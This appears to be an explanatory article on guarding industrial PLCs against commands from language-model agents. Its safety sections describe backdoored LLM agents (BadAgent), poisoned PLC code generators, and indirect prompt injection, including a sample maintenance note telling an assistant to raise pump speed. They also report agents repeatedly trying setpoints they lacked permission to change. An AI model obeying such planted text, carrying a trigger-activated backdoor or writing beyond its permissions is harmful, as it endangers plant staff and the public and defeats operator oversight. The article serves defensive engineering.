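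ADMITBench rejects a proposal that fails any one gate, however well it does on the others, and scores only those that pass them all. Authority and procedure count for 20% of the score, so if ADMITBench used the weighted average alone, a proposal that was perfect except for a forbidden action would still get 80%.

"Verify", "hold" and "escalate" are valid actions for the model to propose. If a sensor shows a bearing at 95 °C but the plant has marked that sensor as suspect, the right proposal may be to send someone to check with a hand-held thermometer. The plant can reduce the model's authority when evidence is poor, but it never extends that authority because the model's output indicates an emergency.

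ADMITBench grades proposals offline and does not guard a live plant. Its first release covers a stirred chemical reactor and a distillation column, with the same team writing the cases for both, and includes no results for any model. For now, it is mainly useful as a list of questions for engineers designing a check.

### What happens without a check, and what a strict one costs

The wire-coating interface in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* shows the risk of letting a language model write to a PLC without an independent check. Before installing the interface on the coating machine, the researchers tested five models on a Siemens PLC with four parameters, using 50 typed commands. Each model carried out between 45 and 49 of the commands correctly.

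Most of the errors came from a lost minus sign. GPT-5 increased the motor speed by 10 when told to reduce it by 10. In other cases, a model applied the same adjustment twice, so an increase of 20 became 40, or read "drop motorspeed 5" as an order to set the speed to 5.

The motor's admission check would catch some of these mistakes. It would reject a setpoint of 5 RPM as far out of range, and the waiting time would block an immediate second adjustment. But an increase of 10 sent in place of a decrease of 10 would pass every rule in the table. Commands that gave the final value instead of a change would prevent the doubled adjustment, since writing 1,580 RPM twice has the same effect as writing it once. The researchers note that human approval could be added. This would help with the sign errors if the operator saw the old and new values side by side.

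Joo and Kim's air-conditioning plant had a single guarded write path with checks much like the motor's. Of its 25 refusals, 11 were of attempts to change the chilled-water setpoint, which the agents had no permission to do. The agents had reason to try, because the plant's documentation advises adjusting the chilled water together with the supply air. An agent that knows how a plant's parts interact will try every setpoint connected to its goal, so competence alone won't keep it within its permissions.

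The strict check kept the agents from fully reaching the target in the temperature task, which was to warm the test chamber by 0.6 °C. The chamber warms by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each degree added to the supply air, and the check allowed the supply air to change by a total of 3 °C. The agents could therefore achieve a rise of about 0.5 °C, which still counted as success because the task accepted anything from 0.3 to 0.9 °C. One run ended after the check refused five requests in a row for a larger change.

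During the runs, setpoints changed only through the guarded path. One of the path's checks, the rule that protects recent human decisions, remains untested. Nobody else wrote to the plant during any run, so the rule never had to block a command.

### Predicting what a command will do

Fixed rules compare a command with numbers that engineers chose in advance. A prediction-based check simulates a command's effect and compares the result with safe limits. Werth and Morris built one into the PLC. It intercepts each Modbus command and maintains a copy of the PLC's memory, assembled from passing traffic. When a command would change a setting, the check runs a copy of the control program at high speed alongside a simple linear model of the plant fitted to recorded data.

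The check allows a command if the predicted pressure stays within limits. If the pressure would move outside them, but not soon, the check allows the command and issues a warning. If danger is imminent, it drops or delays the command. The check also repeats the prediction periodically, in case an earlier command has effects beyond the simulated period.

Werth and Morris ran 100 scenarios on a simulated pipeline and 100 on a simulated water tank, with blocking turned off so that they could observe the actual outcome. The check raised no false alarms, but it missed two of the 45 unsafe pipeline scenarios and four of the 54 unsafe tank scenarios. In most of the misses, the predicted value stopped just short of the limit and the actual value crossed it. Werth and Morris suggest also treating values just below the limit as unsafe, which would presumably catch more of these cases but raise some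 false alarms.

A prediction took 30 to 300 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 3, so for the motor it would be fast enough only for the slower link between the model's server and the PLC.

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested a prediction gate on commands from a language model to a simulated distillation column, which separates a mixture into a light product at the top and a heavy one at the bottom. Every five minutes, the model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposed target purities for the two products. The gate copied the column's current state, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead under the proposed targets, and checked nine constraints on purity, liquid levels, flows and equipment limits. If the run violated any constraint, the gate kept the last targets it had accepted.

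The gate helped when the model made mistakes. At one operating point, the model responded to a jump in feed flow by making the drifting composition its new target in six of ten runs without the gate. With the gate, the median accumulated error fell from 6.40 to 0.49, close to the roughly 0.38 of a conventional controller. Adding one instruction to the prompt also eliminated the fault in all ten runs.

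Over the whole test, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, 534 of them because of how Rosenthal had set the limits. The upper limit on the top product's purity was 99%, the same as the target. The ordinary control system tended to settle up to 0.06 percentage points above the target, and the gate counted this as a violation.

In 318 cases, the gate replaced a bad proposal with the correct target. In 221, it blocked the correct target and replaced it with the same target, which had no effect. In the remaining 51, it had no previously accepted target to fall back on, and the run ended. Fifty of those 51 made up every run at one operating point, where the model had otherwise behaved well, so the gate made that point unusable. Moving the target slightly inside the limit would address most of these problems. The same trouble would arise with a motor whose normal speed equalled its maximum permitted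 speed.

The gate's predictions were also unrealistically accurate. The gate used the same equations as the plant, so its only important error was assuming that disturbances would stay constant. A gate on a real column would have an imperfect model and need wider margins.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex design monitors the plant more than the individual commands. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that selects which one controls the plant (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). In 2017, *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* described Simplex as a 20-year-old architecture for process control.

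For the motor, the trusted controller might be a short program that slows it to 1,200 RPM. The monitor must switch early enough for this to work. Suppose the bearing must stay below 90 °C, warms by up to 0.2 °C between checks, and gains another 3 °C after the motor begins to slow. If the sensor may be wrong by 1 °C, the monitor has to switch at

$$90 - 3 - 0.2 - 1 = 85.8\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

A monitor that checked only whether the next reading would exceed 90 °C might not act until 89.9 °C, and the bearing would then reach 92.9 °C even with a perfect sensor.

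When a plant has several interacting variables, engineers have to work out the region of attraction, the set of states from which the trusted controller can bring the plant back to normal. Standard mathematical methods find a region that lies inside the true one, so they err on the safe side. But if that region is much too small, the monitor takes control from the model when nothing is wrong. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) identifies this underestimate as the main limit on how much freedom Simplex can give a learned controller. The usual alternative, a filter that adjusts each command to keep it safe, can make the commands oscillate rapidly.

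Switching between controllers can also cause instability. If the monitor returned control to the model as soon as the bearing fell to 85.7 °C, the two controllers might alternate every few minutes. Nesti and colleagues list hysteresis among the remedies. Here, that could mean waiting until the bearing has cooled to, say, 80 °C before returning control to the model.

Proving that the trusted controller is safe can be difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues avoid the need for that proof in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). Their decision module always holds a backup plan, a sequence of commands that, starting from the plant's present state, would keep it safe indefinitely. When the untrusted controller proposes a command, other software tries to extend it into a new plan. If the module can verify that the new plan is safe, it stores the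 plan and carries out the command. Otherwise it discards the proposal and takes the next step of the old plan.

The safety proof is by induction, starting from a safe plan. At each step, the module either follows the current plan or replaces it with another safe one, and the remainder of a safe plan is still safe. The plant therefore always has a safe plan, whatever the untrusted controller proposes. In a simulation of 15 aircraft crossing a circle, neural networks alone caused a collision, while the same networks under this scheme kept the aircraft 1,500 feet apart.

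The proof requires an accurate model of the plant, including the range of possible disturbances, and a state in which the plant can safely remain. A pump can usually be stopped safely, but a reactor whose contents generate heat may have no such simple safe state, because stopping its coolant pump could be the worst possible action.

Certifying the learned controller once, before installation, would be simpler than checking its commands during operation, but it does not remove the need for those checks. Jang and colleagues' method stress-tests a controller in simulation and then approves it, rejects it or abstains, in which case a conventional controller runs the plant. About 4.4% of the approvals in their tests were wrong. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that evidence from such tests always leaves a gap, because operating conditions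 differ from test conditions, and recommends adding checks during operation. Certifying the model also gives no protection against a command that an intruder sends with the model's key.

### Small steps and false readings

An attacker who knows about a check can try to get past it by sending many small commands that are each allowed but together cause harm, or by falsifying the readings the check relies on.

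| Method | Many small commands | False state readings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Stops them only if a rule limits the total | Range and step limits still work; rules about the plant's condition fail |
| Prediction | Stops them once the predicted result crosses a limit within the simulated period | Starts from the wrong state and may approve a dangerous command |
| Simplex | Switches when the plant nears the boundary, however it got there | May not switch at all |

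With the limit of 100 RPM in 10 minutes, the motor takes about 40 minutes to cross its whole range instead of 80 seconds. This gives operators time to notice but doesn't stop an attacker from driving the motor across that range. An attacker could also alternate between commands for 1,500 and 1,550 RPM. The net change never exceeds 50 RPM, so the limit allows it, but the motor changes speed 360 times an hour, which may wear out the machinery. Catching this requires a separate limit on the total change in speed, counting both increases and decreases.

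Commands to different tags can also be harmful in combination. The pump may be safe at 1,600 RPM with the outlet valve open, and at 1,200 RPM with the valve nearly closed, but not at 1,600 RPM with the valve nearly closed. Rules that check one tag at a time would allow both changes. Predicting the effect of the second change could reveal the danger, if the model used for the prediction includes the valve.

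In Rosenthal's column, the gate's prediction missed the danger of a series of small steps. When the model began to follow the drifting composition, each new target looked stable for the next 30 minutes, and the gate accepted it with all nine constraints satisfied. The gate did not simulate the targets that the model would propose later, and the danger came from those. It intervened only when the drift neared a limit. By then the last accepted target had drifted too, so the gate held the column at an off-target composition. None of the runs that Rosenthal examined for recovery returned to the target within the hour.

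Simplex with a correct boundary stops such a sequence before it breaks a safety limit, because its decision depends on the plant's state rather than the size of each command. It would not have kept the column on target either, since the bad product was still within the safety limits. Every method here protects only the quantities that engineers have written into it, so slow bearing wear and a safe but worthless product would each need their own rule.

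False readings are harder to deal with because they give the check the wrong starting state. Suppose the pipe's limit is 6 bar, the true pressure is 5.8 and an attacker has made the sensor report 5.3. The model orders a speed that will add 0.4 bar. The predicted pressure is 5.7, so the gateway approves the command, and the true pressure reaches 6.2. A Simplex monitor with the same sensor would leave the model in control. The proof of Mehmood and colleagues would no longer apply either, because their module would be verifying plans for a state the plant is not in.

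The fixed speed range still works in this case because it doesn't depend on a pressure sensor, which is a good reason to keep simple limits beneath a sophisticated prediction. Engineers can also add a second pressure sensor on a separate cable, or compare the pressure with the motor's power draw, and have the check refuse further speed increases when the two readings disagree. The attacker then has to falsify both consistently, which takes more access and more knowledge of the plant.

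### Why the safety instrumented system must stay separate

A safety instrumented system acts when the plant approaches a dangerous state, whatever the cause. Werth and Morris describe it as independent of the PLC, possibly with its own sensors and actuators, and usually on an isolated network. An admission check can't replace it because the check examines commands, and a valve can stick or a pipe can block without any command.

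As a simplified example, suppose the ordinary controls and their checks fail to stop a dangerous rise in pressure once in 100 times, and the safety system also fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, both happen together once in 10,000 times. But if both depend on one pressure sensor that is wrong once in 200 times, the combined failure rate is at least one in 200, or 50 times as high. An attacker makes the risk even greater, because someone who can falsify the shared sensor can defeat both protections at any time.

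Separate hardware isn't enough if the two systems share a design. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate computers are still vulnerable to faults in their shared design, which is why Simplex pairs the complex controller with a different, simpler one. According to *GURU* (2026), the main concern of this kind in nuclear plants is software faults shared by every identical copy, and engineers guard against them by using diverse designs. For the motor, a second copy of the model would be a poor safety system, since the same false reading would probably cause errors in both copies. Two PLCs of the same type may also share a weakness that lets one attacker into both.

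Isolation of safety systems has failed before. Werth and Morris cite Triton, malware that targeted the safety system of a petrochemical plant, and note that a safety system is often itself a kind of PLC. The US warning of August 2026 about Siemens equipment also listed some safety controllers as targets. The model's server should therefore be unable to write to the safety system, whether to change a limit, reset a shutdown or load a program. If the model needs the safety system's readings, a one-way connection can supply them.

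An attacker can halt production even when the safety system works, because the system protects the plant by stopping it. In a simulated attack, Werth and Morris's safety system cut off the pump when the pressure reached the limit. The pressure still rose somewhat past the limit, and it rose further when the attacker had run the pump at full speed than at 10%, so the limit has to be set well below the pipe's burst pressure. Staff who mistook the shutdown for an ordinary fault might restart the pipeline with the attacker still connected. An admission check can prevent some of these shutdowns, and staff can use its log to see which command came just before one.

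A good admission check may tempt the owner to relax the safety system, for example by raising its shutdown limit from 6 to 6.3 bar to avoid unnecessary stops. The owner would then rely on the check for faults it cannot detect, such as the stuck valve.

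## What if the model's computer or the controller itself is compromised?

A secure channel protects messages only between the computers that hold its keys. An intruder on the model's server can therefore send harmful commands that pass every cryptographic check. Similarly, an intruder inside the PLC can run the motor at 1,700 RPM while sending the model an authenticated false reading of 1,500 RPM, and the model then bases its next setpoint on that reading.

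### Altered software and altered models

An intruder on the server may not need to alter the model, because ordinary software scales the readings before the model receives them and turns its outputs into commands. Changing one scaling constant would give the model wrong inputs, just as falsified pressure readings do, even though the sensor, the model and the link all work correctly.

Replacing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, takes more preparation but can be harder to notice. The new model may contain a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes BadAgent, an experiment in which researchers planted backdoors in language-model agents by adding malicious examples to their training data. The attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time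 when the trigger was present, and the agents never took the covert actions without it. Further training on clean data generally left the success rate above 90%.

BadAgent's agents browsed the web, shopped and used an operating system, so its figures don't carry over directly to a motor. The main experiments also poisoned half of the task's training data, which an outsider could rarely do. But testers in a plant would face the same difficulty, because engineers who try a new model on a month of normal readings will not find the backdoor unless those readings happen to include the trigger.

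Backdoors can also reach the PLC's program. In *Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots*, An, Liu and colleagues present an attack on language models that write PLC code. They designed six patterns of malicious logic for PLCs and used them to create poisoned training samples. When an engineer loads malicious code from such a model, access controls do not block it because the engineer's account is valid.

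### What signatures and attestation can prove

An engineer can protect the model against replacement by signing its file after testing. The server's loading software then checks the signature and refuses a file that has changed. The signature should also cover the scaling constants, or an intruder can alter those instead. A valid signature shows only that the file is the one the engineer approved, so signing does not protect against a backdoor that was already in the model during testing.

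An old model's signature also remains valid, so an intruder could reinstall a version with a known fault in order to exploit it. To prevent this, the loader needs a record of the oldest version it may accept, kept where the intruder cannot reset it. Das and colleagues tested this kind of protection for message counters, using a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip with a counter that only goes up. They restored out-of-date records on five devices in 150 trials. The devices reused 19,200 message numbers without the chip, but with it they detected every out-of-date record and reused none. A similar counter could store the minimum model version.

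A TPM can also hold the server's private key and sign with it on request, without revealing it. An intruder then can't copy the key to another computer, but can still get signatures from the chip while in control of the server. The keys that protect individual messages usually sit in ordinary memory, where the intruder may be able to read them. Staff should therefore close every open channel after removing an intruder, even if the private key never left the chip.

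Remote attestation goes further by making a device prove what software it runs. *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (2025) describes a procedure in which another computer, the verifier, sends the device a fresh challenge so that an old answer can't be reused. The device uses a secret key to compute a MAC or signature over the challenge and the contents of its memory. The verifier compares the result with the one it expects from approved software. The device's other software must not have access to the key, because malware that had it could compute the answer a clean device would give.

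For the motor, the gateway in front of the PLC could be the verifier and refuse setpoints from a server that had failed its latest check. According to *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026), a Linux module can extend these checks to software that starts after the server has booted. Engineers have to configure which files the module measures, and they would need to include the model's weights.

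Checking a complete 355-megabyte OpenPLC installation on a Raspberry Pi 5 took Das and colleagues 0.39 seconds when the files were already in memory and 8.35 seconds when the device had to read them from storage. Their tests of the PLC's control cycle avoided this delay by using a 4-kilobyte stand-in for the software. At the slower rate, checking a 5-megabyte control model would take about a tenth of a second, and a 14-gigabyte language model about five and a half minutes. A server with faster storage would need less time, but a plant with a large model would probably still check it at start-up and only occasionally afterwards.

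An intruder can exploit the time between checks. Das and colleagues' threat model excludes changes made to memory after a measurement, attacks on the measuring software itself, and physical theft of the key. If the server measures only the files on disk, an intruder who changes the weights in memory may go undetected until the next restart, or longer if they repeat the attack after each restart. Neither attestation nor a signature can reveal a backdoor in a model that the engineer has approved.

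### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An attacker can misdirect a language-model agent without changing its weights or software. The agent may read manuals, maintenance notes, alarm messages and web pages, and it can mistake text in them for instructions. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) defines this attack, indirect prompt injection, as one in which the attacker never communicates with the model directly. For example, a maintenance note might contain an instruction for any assistant reading it to raise the pump speed before continuing. Attestation would find nothing wrong, and the server would authenticate the resulting command.

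*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites two benchmarks in which such attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time across leading models, and success rates of 50% to 80% against coding agents. These tests predate the newest models, which may resist these attacks better. Even a much lower rate would be a problem for an agent that reads new text all day.

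In *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, the blogger veganmosfet (2025) tried the attack on industrial software. An open-source program connected a language-model assistant to a mock-up of Siemens WinCC, which operators use to supervise a plant, and let the assistant read and write control tags. Hidden instructions made the assistant act on the mock-up without the user intending it. In a later test, reported in *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, veganmosfet (2025) put the instructions on a web page that the agent fetched, and every model tested failed to resist them. Both were informal experiments by one person, who used no real machinery and reported no success rates. They show, however, that the ordinary components for connecting an assistant to a plant don't stop the attack by themselves.

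Measurements and logs can contain instructions too. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on agents that manage computer systems, in which specially written requests left misleading entries in the monitoring data. The agents acted on these entries and compromised the systems. Cleaning the data according to its expected structure blocked the attacks without harming normal performance. In a plant, software could pass a pressure reading to the agent only as a number within the sensor's range and remove any attached text. A technician's note is much harder to clean this way because the text is the useful part.

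The admission check is then the main remaining barrier, so it should run on a different machine from the agent. At Joo and Kim's air-conditioning plant, one server hosts the plant's language-model assistant, a web page for changing setpoints and the log of readings. An intruder who took it over might be able to send a command and then erase the evidence from the log.

### When several applications share a PLC

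Moving the model into the PLC removes the server, but the model may then share the PLC with other applications. Modern PLCs can run applications for diagnostics, logging or cloud connections alongside the main control program, and these may be able to write to the same variables. A compromised diagnostic application could change the model's speed setpoint from 1,500 to 1,550 RPM, and the new value would still pass a range check.

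*MARS* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) addresses this by checking which application wrote each value. The plant's engineers list the applications that may change each variable. Before installation, MARS runs all the software on a virtual PLC, a software copy of the controller that records every write and which application made it. A write by an application not listed for that variable raises an alarm, even if the value is normal.

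A malicious application may behave well in this trial and attack only in the real plant, where the PLC does not record which application wrote each variable. MARS therefore keeps a virtual PLC running alongside the real one with the same applications and inputs. After each control cycle, it checks whether each variable that changed on the real PLC also changed in the same way on the virtual one, in the same cycle, the one before or the one after. A match identifies the application that made the change. If there is no match, MARS lists the applications that ran on the virtual PLC during those three cycles. If none of them is allowed to write the variable, it reports a violation. It identifies the application responsible only if a single candidate remains.

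The tests used a small manufacturing line, a chemical process and a water-treatment system, each with a different PLC platform. Abbas and Xu devised 15 attacks that wrote normal-looking values and had a measurable effect. In one, a diagnostic application marked a good workpiece for disposal before the application that reads its tag had finished. MARS detected all 15 in the trial before installation. In 150 runs where the malicious write happened only on the real PLC, it detected every violation and identified the responsible application in 140. In the other ten it listed several possible sources, and it never identified the wrong application. A detector based on process state caught four of the 15 attacks, and one based on network commands caught three.

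MARS raised no false alarms in 59,810 legitimate updates, but statistically the true rate could still be as high as about one in 20,000. With 8,640 setpoints a day, that could mean a false alarm every two or three days. The median time to a decision was between 24 and 33 milliseconds, depending on the testbed. MARS adds no monitoring code to the real PLC, but the plant has to run and maintain a virtual one. It also detects a write only after it has happened. In 33 milliseconds, the drive on the motor bench could change speed by about 13 RPM, which is easy to reverse, but a workpiece may already be on its way to being wrongly discarded.

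Attribution gets harder on a busy PLC. MARS always identified the application responsible when only one was active around the time of the attack, but it did so in only 70% of runs when four or five were active. A more serious gap is that MARS reports only an ambiguous origin when the suspects include an application that is allowed to write the variable. For example, if the diagnostic application overwrites the speed setpoint just as the model is running, both become suspects. This never happened in the 150 runs, but Abbas and Xu assume an attacker who can choose when to write, so the attacker could aim for that moment.

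MARS also can't detect an application that misuses a permission it legitimately has. It can protect the model's setpoint from other applications and detect when the model writes to anything else. But if the model itself is compromised and orders a harmful speed, MARS raises no alarm, because the model is authorised to write that setpoint.

### How PLCs protect their own programs

MARS trusts the PLC's main control program, but attackers have changed such programs in real plants. *CISA and FBI Warn That Malware-Free Cyber Attacks Are Hijacking PLCs*, from the security vendor swIDch, describes the Iranian-linked campaign in the US agencies' advisory of July 2026. The intruders used stolen but valid credentials and the manufacturers' own engineering software. They copied PLC programs, disabled some of the shutdown and alarm logic, and loaded the altered versions back, while operators' screens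 still showed a normal status. Login checks and encrypted connections would not have stopped them, because they used both as a legitimate engineer would.

PLC makers build in protections against altered programs. Alsabbagh (2023), in *Investigating Security Issues in Programmable Logic Controllers and Related Protocols*, tested two on Siemens equipment. The older S7-300 relies on a password, but its authentication did not reliably distinguish a new login from a replay of an old one. Alsabbagh got altered logic into the PLC and used a fake PLC to help hide the change. The newer S7-1500 adds a cryptographic integrity check, which Siemens had reportedly said made it fully resistant to such attacks. The S7-1500 still accepted a malicious interrupt block, which is code that runs when a particular event occurs, such as the clock reaching a set time.

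The S7-1500 result is more worrying because the check that failed was designed for this purpose. An interrupt block can also lie dormant until its event occurs, so the PLC may pass every functional test before then. The thesis dates from 2023, and later firmware may behave differently. An owner can still compare the program in the PLC with a signed copy kept offline. A direct cable is safer for this, because an attacker on the network may be able to answer in the PLC's place.

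### Detecting tampering from behaviour

Remote attestation would be a more direct test, but many PLCs have no suitable security chip, and their makers seldom give outsiders access to the firmware. Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2021), in *Code Integrity Attestation for PLCs using Black Box Neural Network Predictions*, therefore checked the commands a PLC sends. They used SWaT, a small but complete water-treatment plant in Singapore with six PLCs. They ran copies of the PLCs' programs on random inputs and trained neural networks to predict the resulting commands to pumps and valves. A separate small computer can then compare each real command with the prediction.

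The networks detected all 120 altered programs in the test. But the alterations were random, and the researchers ran the programs on offline copies, using only inputs for which the altered program gave a different command. On four hours of real data, one of the six networks was wrong about 24% of the time because it misjudged one common combination of inputs. After the researchers corrected this error and retrained the network, its error rate fell to one in 10,000, which is still about nine false alarms a day at one prediction a second.

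Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the networks and can falsify sensor readings to make the prediction match a tampered PLC. By altering readings by up to 10%, the attacker could cause a wrong prediction in 61% of cases, but could produce the one needed to match the PLC in only 1.6%. The method's main weakness is that it can't detect a change until the change affects a command, so it would miss a dormant interrupt block. It also needs a faithful copy of the program. An owner with such a copy could run it and compare its commands exactly with the PLC's, but the researchers preferred neural networks because they conceal the code and are hard to deceive at the same time as the PLC.

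Security contractors often have no such copy. Zhou, Sourav and colleagues (2025), in *SRLR*, report that several state-owned operators classify their PLC code as confidential. SRLR works out a formula for the PLC's logic from recorded sensor readings and commands. A neural network proposes formulas, receives a higher score for those that fit the data with few symbols, and gradually improves its proposals. In one test the PLC's true rule for smoothing a reading was

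$$y_t = 0.8\,x_t + 0.16\,x_{t-1} + 0.032\,x_{t-2}$$

where $x_t$ is the latest reading. From data with deliberate errors, SRLR recovered the coefficients 0.7985, 0.1628 and 0.0305. It can also handle controllers that switch between several formulas and those that respond to how fast a reading changes or how long an error lasts. Once it has the formula, it raises an alarm when the PLC's commands depart from it for long enough. An engineer can read the formula and find out which rule the PLC broke, which is difficult with a neural network.

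The threat model assumes that an attacker has changed the PLC's logic or firmware but that the sensors are genuine. Zhou and colleagues tested SRLR on a simulated power-grid frequency controller and on recordings from SWaT. In the results below, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, recall is the share of attacked data points that raised an alarm, and F1 combines the two.

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
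|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: false commands inserted into the controller's output | 100% | 99.6% | 0.998 |
| Grid: controller settings altered | 99.8% | 99.3% | 0.996 |
| Grid: controller repeatedly disabled for short periods | 99.8% | 96.9% | 0.982 |
| SWaT recordings | 98.2% | 72.3% | 0.833 |

These are best-case figures, because Zhou and colleagues tried every alarm threshold and reported the one with the highest F1, while a plant has to choose its threshold before an attack. On the grid, an ordinary neural network did almost as well, with F1 scores between 0.973 and 0.992, so SRLR's advantage there is mostly that engineers can understand its alarms. On SWaT, the best alternative reached an F1 of 0.760.

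The SWaT recordings are also a poor test of the intended threat, because their 36 attacks falsified sensor or actuator values and did not alter PLC programs. Eleven of the attacks changed sensors with no fixed relationship to any command, and the researchers had to add simple range limits for these. The false-alarm rate was 0.68%, or roughly 2,700 of the 395,000 normal data points. Many of these false alarms could belong to the same few events, such as a tank taking time to return to normal after an attack. Training took 4.1 hours for SWaT and 5.7 hours for the grid. Zhou and colleagues do not report the delay before an alarm.

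SRLR can't recover controllers that solve an optimisation problem at each step, because no short formula describes them. The same is probably true of a neural network running inside a PLC. SRLR could still check the conventional logic that carries out the model's commands. If an altered program on the motor bench sent the drive the number for 1,700 RPM when the setpoint was 1,500, the formula would no longer hold, whatever the PLC reported to the operator.

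For this to work, the monitor must read the number from the cable that runs to the drive, because a compromised PLC could misreport what it had sent. If the plant encrypts that cable's traffic with PROFINET's security class 3, the monitor needs its own key, and the plant has one more computer to protect.

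## What should the plant do when it stops trusting the model?

Blocking a suspicious model can endanger a plant even when there is no attacker, because the plant keeps running without the model's adjustments. Suppose the motor drives the pump that keeps a pipe at 5 bar, and the gateway blocks the model while the motor is running at 1,560 RPM. If several water users then close their valves, the motor should slow down, but it stays at 1,560 RPM and the pressure climbs towards the pipe's limit of 6 bar.

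If the plant disconnected the model at every alarm from a monitor as accurate as the PLC-checking network that Chen and colleagues retrained, false alarms would make it change controllers about nine times a day. An attacker could also get the model disconnected by sending badly forged messages in its name, so the gateway should discard messages with invalid authentication codes without counting them against the model.

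John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, says some old systems can't be isolated from the network without serious operational problems (quoted in The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

### Four ways to run the motor without the model

| Response | What the motor does | A process for which this would be wrong |
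|---|---|---|
| Hold the last setpoint | Stays at 1,560 RPM | Filling a tank, which eventually overflows |
| Move to a preset safe value | Slows to 1,200 RPM | Feeding water to a steam boiler, which needs more or less water as steam demand changes |
| Hand over to a fallback controller | Follows a simple program that holds the pressure at 5 bar | The ENEOS distillation column, where conventional automation had failed to do the operators' job |
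| Stop | Slows to a standstill | Pumping coolant to a reactor whose contents generate heat |

Holding the setpoint suits a short gap because it changes nothing and is easy to reverse. But if an intruder has just raised the speed to 1,640 RPM, holding keeps the pump at that speed. Switching to a preset speed avoids this, but a speed that is safe for the pump may leave too little pressure for a fire sprinkler at the end of the pipe.

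The fallback controller is usually the best choice for a long outage, unless it shares the model's problem. If the pressure sensor reads 0.5 bar too low, a conventional program will speed up the pump just as the model did. If an intruder has altered the PLC, a fallback program in the same PLC may be altered too, and staff would have to run the drive from its own panel.

These responses also work in sequence. The motor could hold its speed for a few seconds, switch to the fallback controller, and stop only if the pressure or the bearing temperature reached a limit. Engineers need to choose the sequence in advance for each stage of production, since a reactor that can safely stop while empty may need its coolant pump an hour later.

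### Seeing, influencing and commanding

*Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Lotto, Brighente and Conti, proposes restricting a device selectively instead of cutting it off. A zero-trust enforcement point on the message path can often only allow or block a connection. The paper replaces that choice with three permissions: whether people can see a device's measurements, how far those measurements may influence automatic control, and whether the device may issue commands.

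If the pressure sensor is suspect, the controller can ignore its reading of 4.5 bar while the operator still sees it and compares it with a gauge on the pipe. A suspect model server can keep displaying proposed setpoints but lose its permission to write them. Revoking that permission is not enough on its own, because an attacker who can falsify measurements may still steer the plant through any controller that relies on them.

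The framework adds two components to the standard zero-trust design. The Telemetry Broker sits in the measurement path and determines who can see each measurement and how much weight automatic functions give it. This works only if every measurement that can reach a controller passes through the broker. The Safety Engine, part of the policy decision point, selects one of five modes for each device or function.

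| Mode | Commands | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All that policy permits | Visible, with normal influence |
| Guarded | Only within tighter limits | Visible, with reduced influence or extra checks |
| Observation-only | None that change the plant | Selected ones visible, with little or no influence |
| Safe-local | Remote commands removed or limited; local protection continues | Only those needed for local safety and recovery |
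| Isolated | None, except protected recovery actions | None, except a protected path for recovery |

The modes are not in order of safety. Isolating a generator, for example, may be worse for a power grid than leaving it under slightly suspect control.

### How the Safety Engine selects a response

The Safety Engine first discards every response that would break a fixed condition, such as a pressure limit. It then scores the rest and picks the lowest total:

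$$\text{score} = \lambda_1 R_{\text{attack}} + \lambda_2 C_{\text{performance}} + \lambda_3 R_{\text{restriction}} + \lambda_4 C_{\text{switching}}$$

The four terms are the attack risk that remains, the loss of normal performance, the physical harm that the restriction itself causes, and the cost of changing modes. The $\lambda$ values are weights that the plant's owner chooses. The third term is the unusual one:

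$$R_{\text{restriction}} = \text{average of } \max(0,\ H_{\text{response}} - H_{\text{reference}})$$

Here $H$ is the predicted physical harm, and the reference is a fixed alternative, such as continuing without new restrictions. Both predictions assume no further attack, so harm from the attacker counts only in the first term.

In an invented example for the motor, the pressure must stay between 3 and 6 bar for the next ten minutes, water demand is falling, and all four weights are 1.

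| Response | Predicted pressure | Attack risk | Performance | Restriction | Switching | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model in control | 4.9 to 5.1 bar | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Limit the model to small steps | 4.8 to 5.6 bar | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Use the fallback controller | 4.7 to 5.3 bar | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Hold 1,560 RPM | Up to 6.2 bar | | | | | Discarded |
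| Stop | Below 3 bar | | | | | Discarded |

Stopping the motor would remove all of the attacker's influence over it, but the Safety Engine never scores that response because it breaks the pressure condition. The Safety Engine selects the fallback controller from the remaining responses. If every response broke a condition, it would record which conditions failed and use a fallback that engineers had declared in advance.

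It also has to examine restrictions in combination, because ignoring either of two pressure sensors may be harmless, but ignoring both leaves the controller with no pressure reading.

### What happened on a simulated power grid

Lotto and colleagues tested the framework on the IEEE 30-bus system, a standard test network with 30 connection points, 41 lines and six controllable generators. Software combines 55 measurements of power flow to estimate the state of the grid, and an optimisation program uses the estimate to set the generators. The program is not trained on data, but a machine-learning controller could take its place.

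Each run began with five compromised measurement points, and the compromise could spread to connected points. The attacker tried to keep the false measurements consistent with one another so that they would pass the grid's check for bad data. The Safety Engine received alerts that had a 90% chance of detecting a compromise and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

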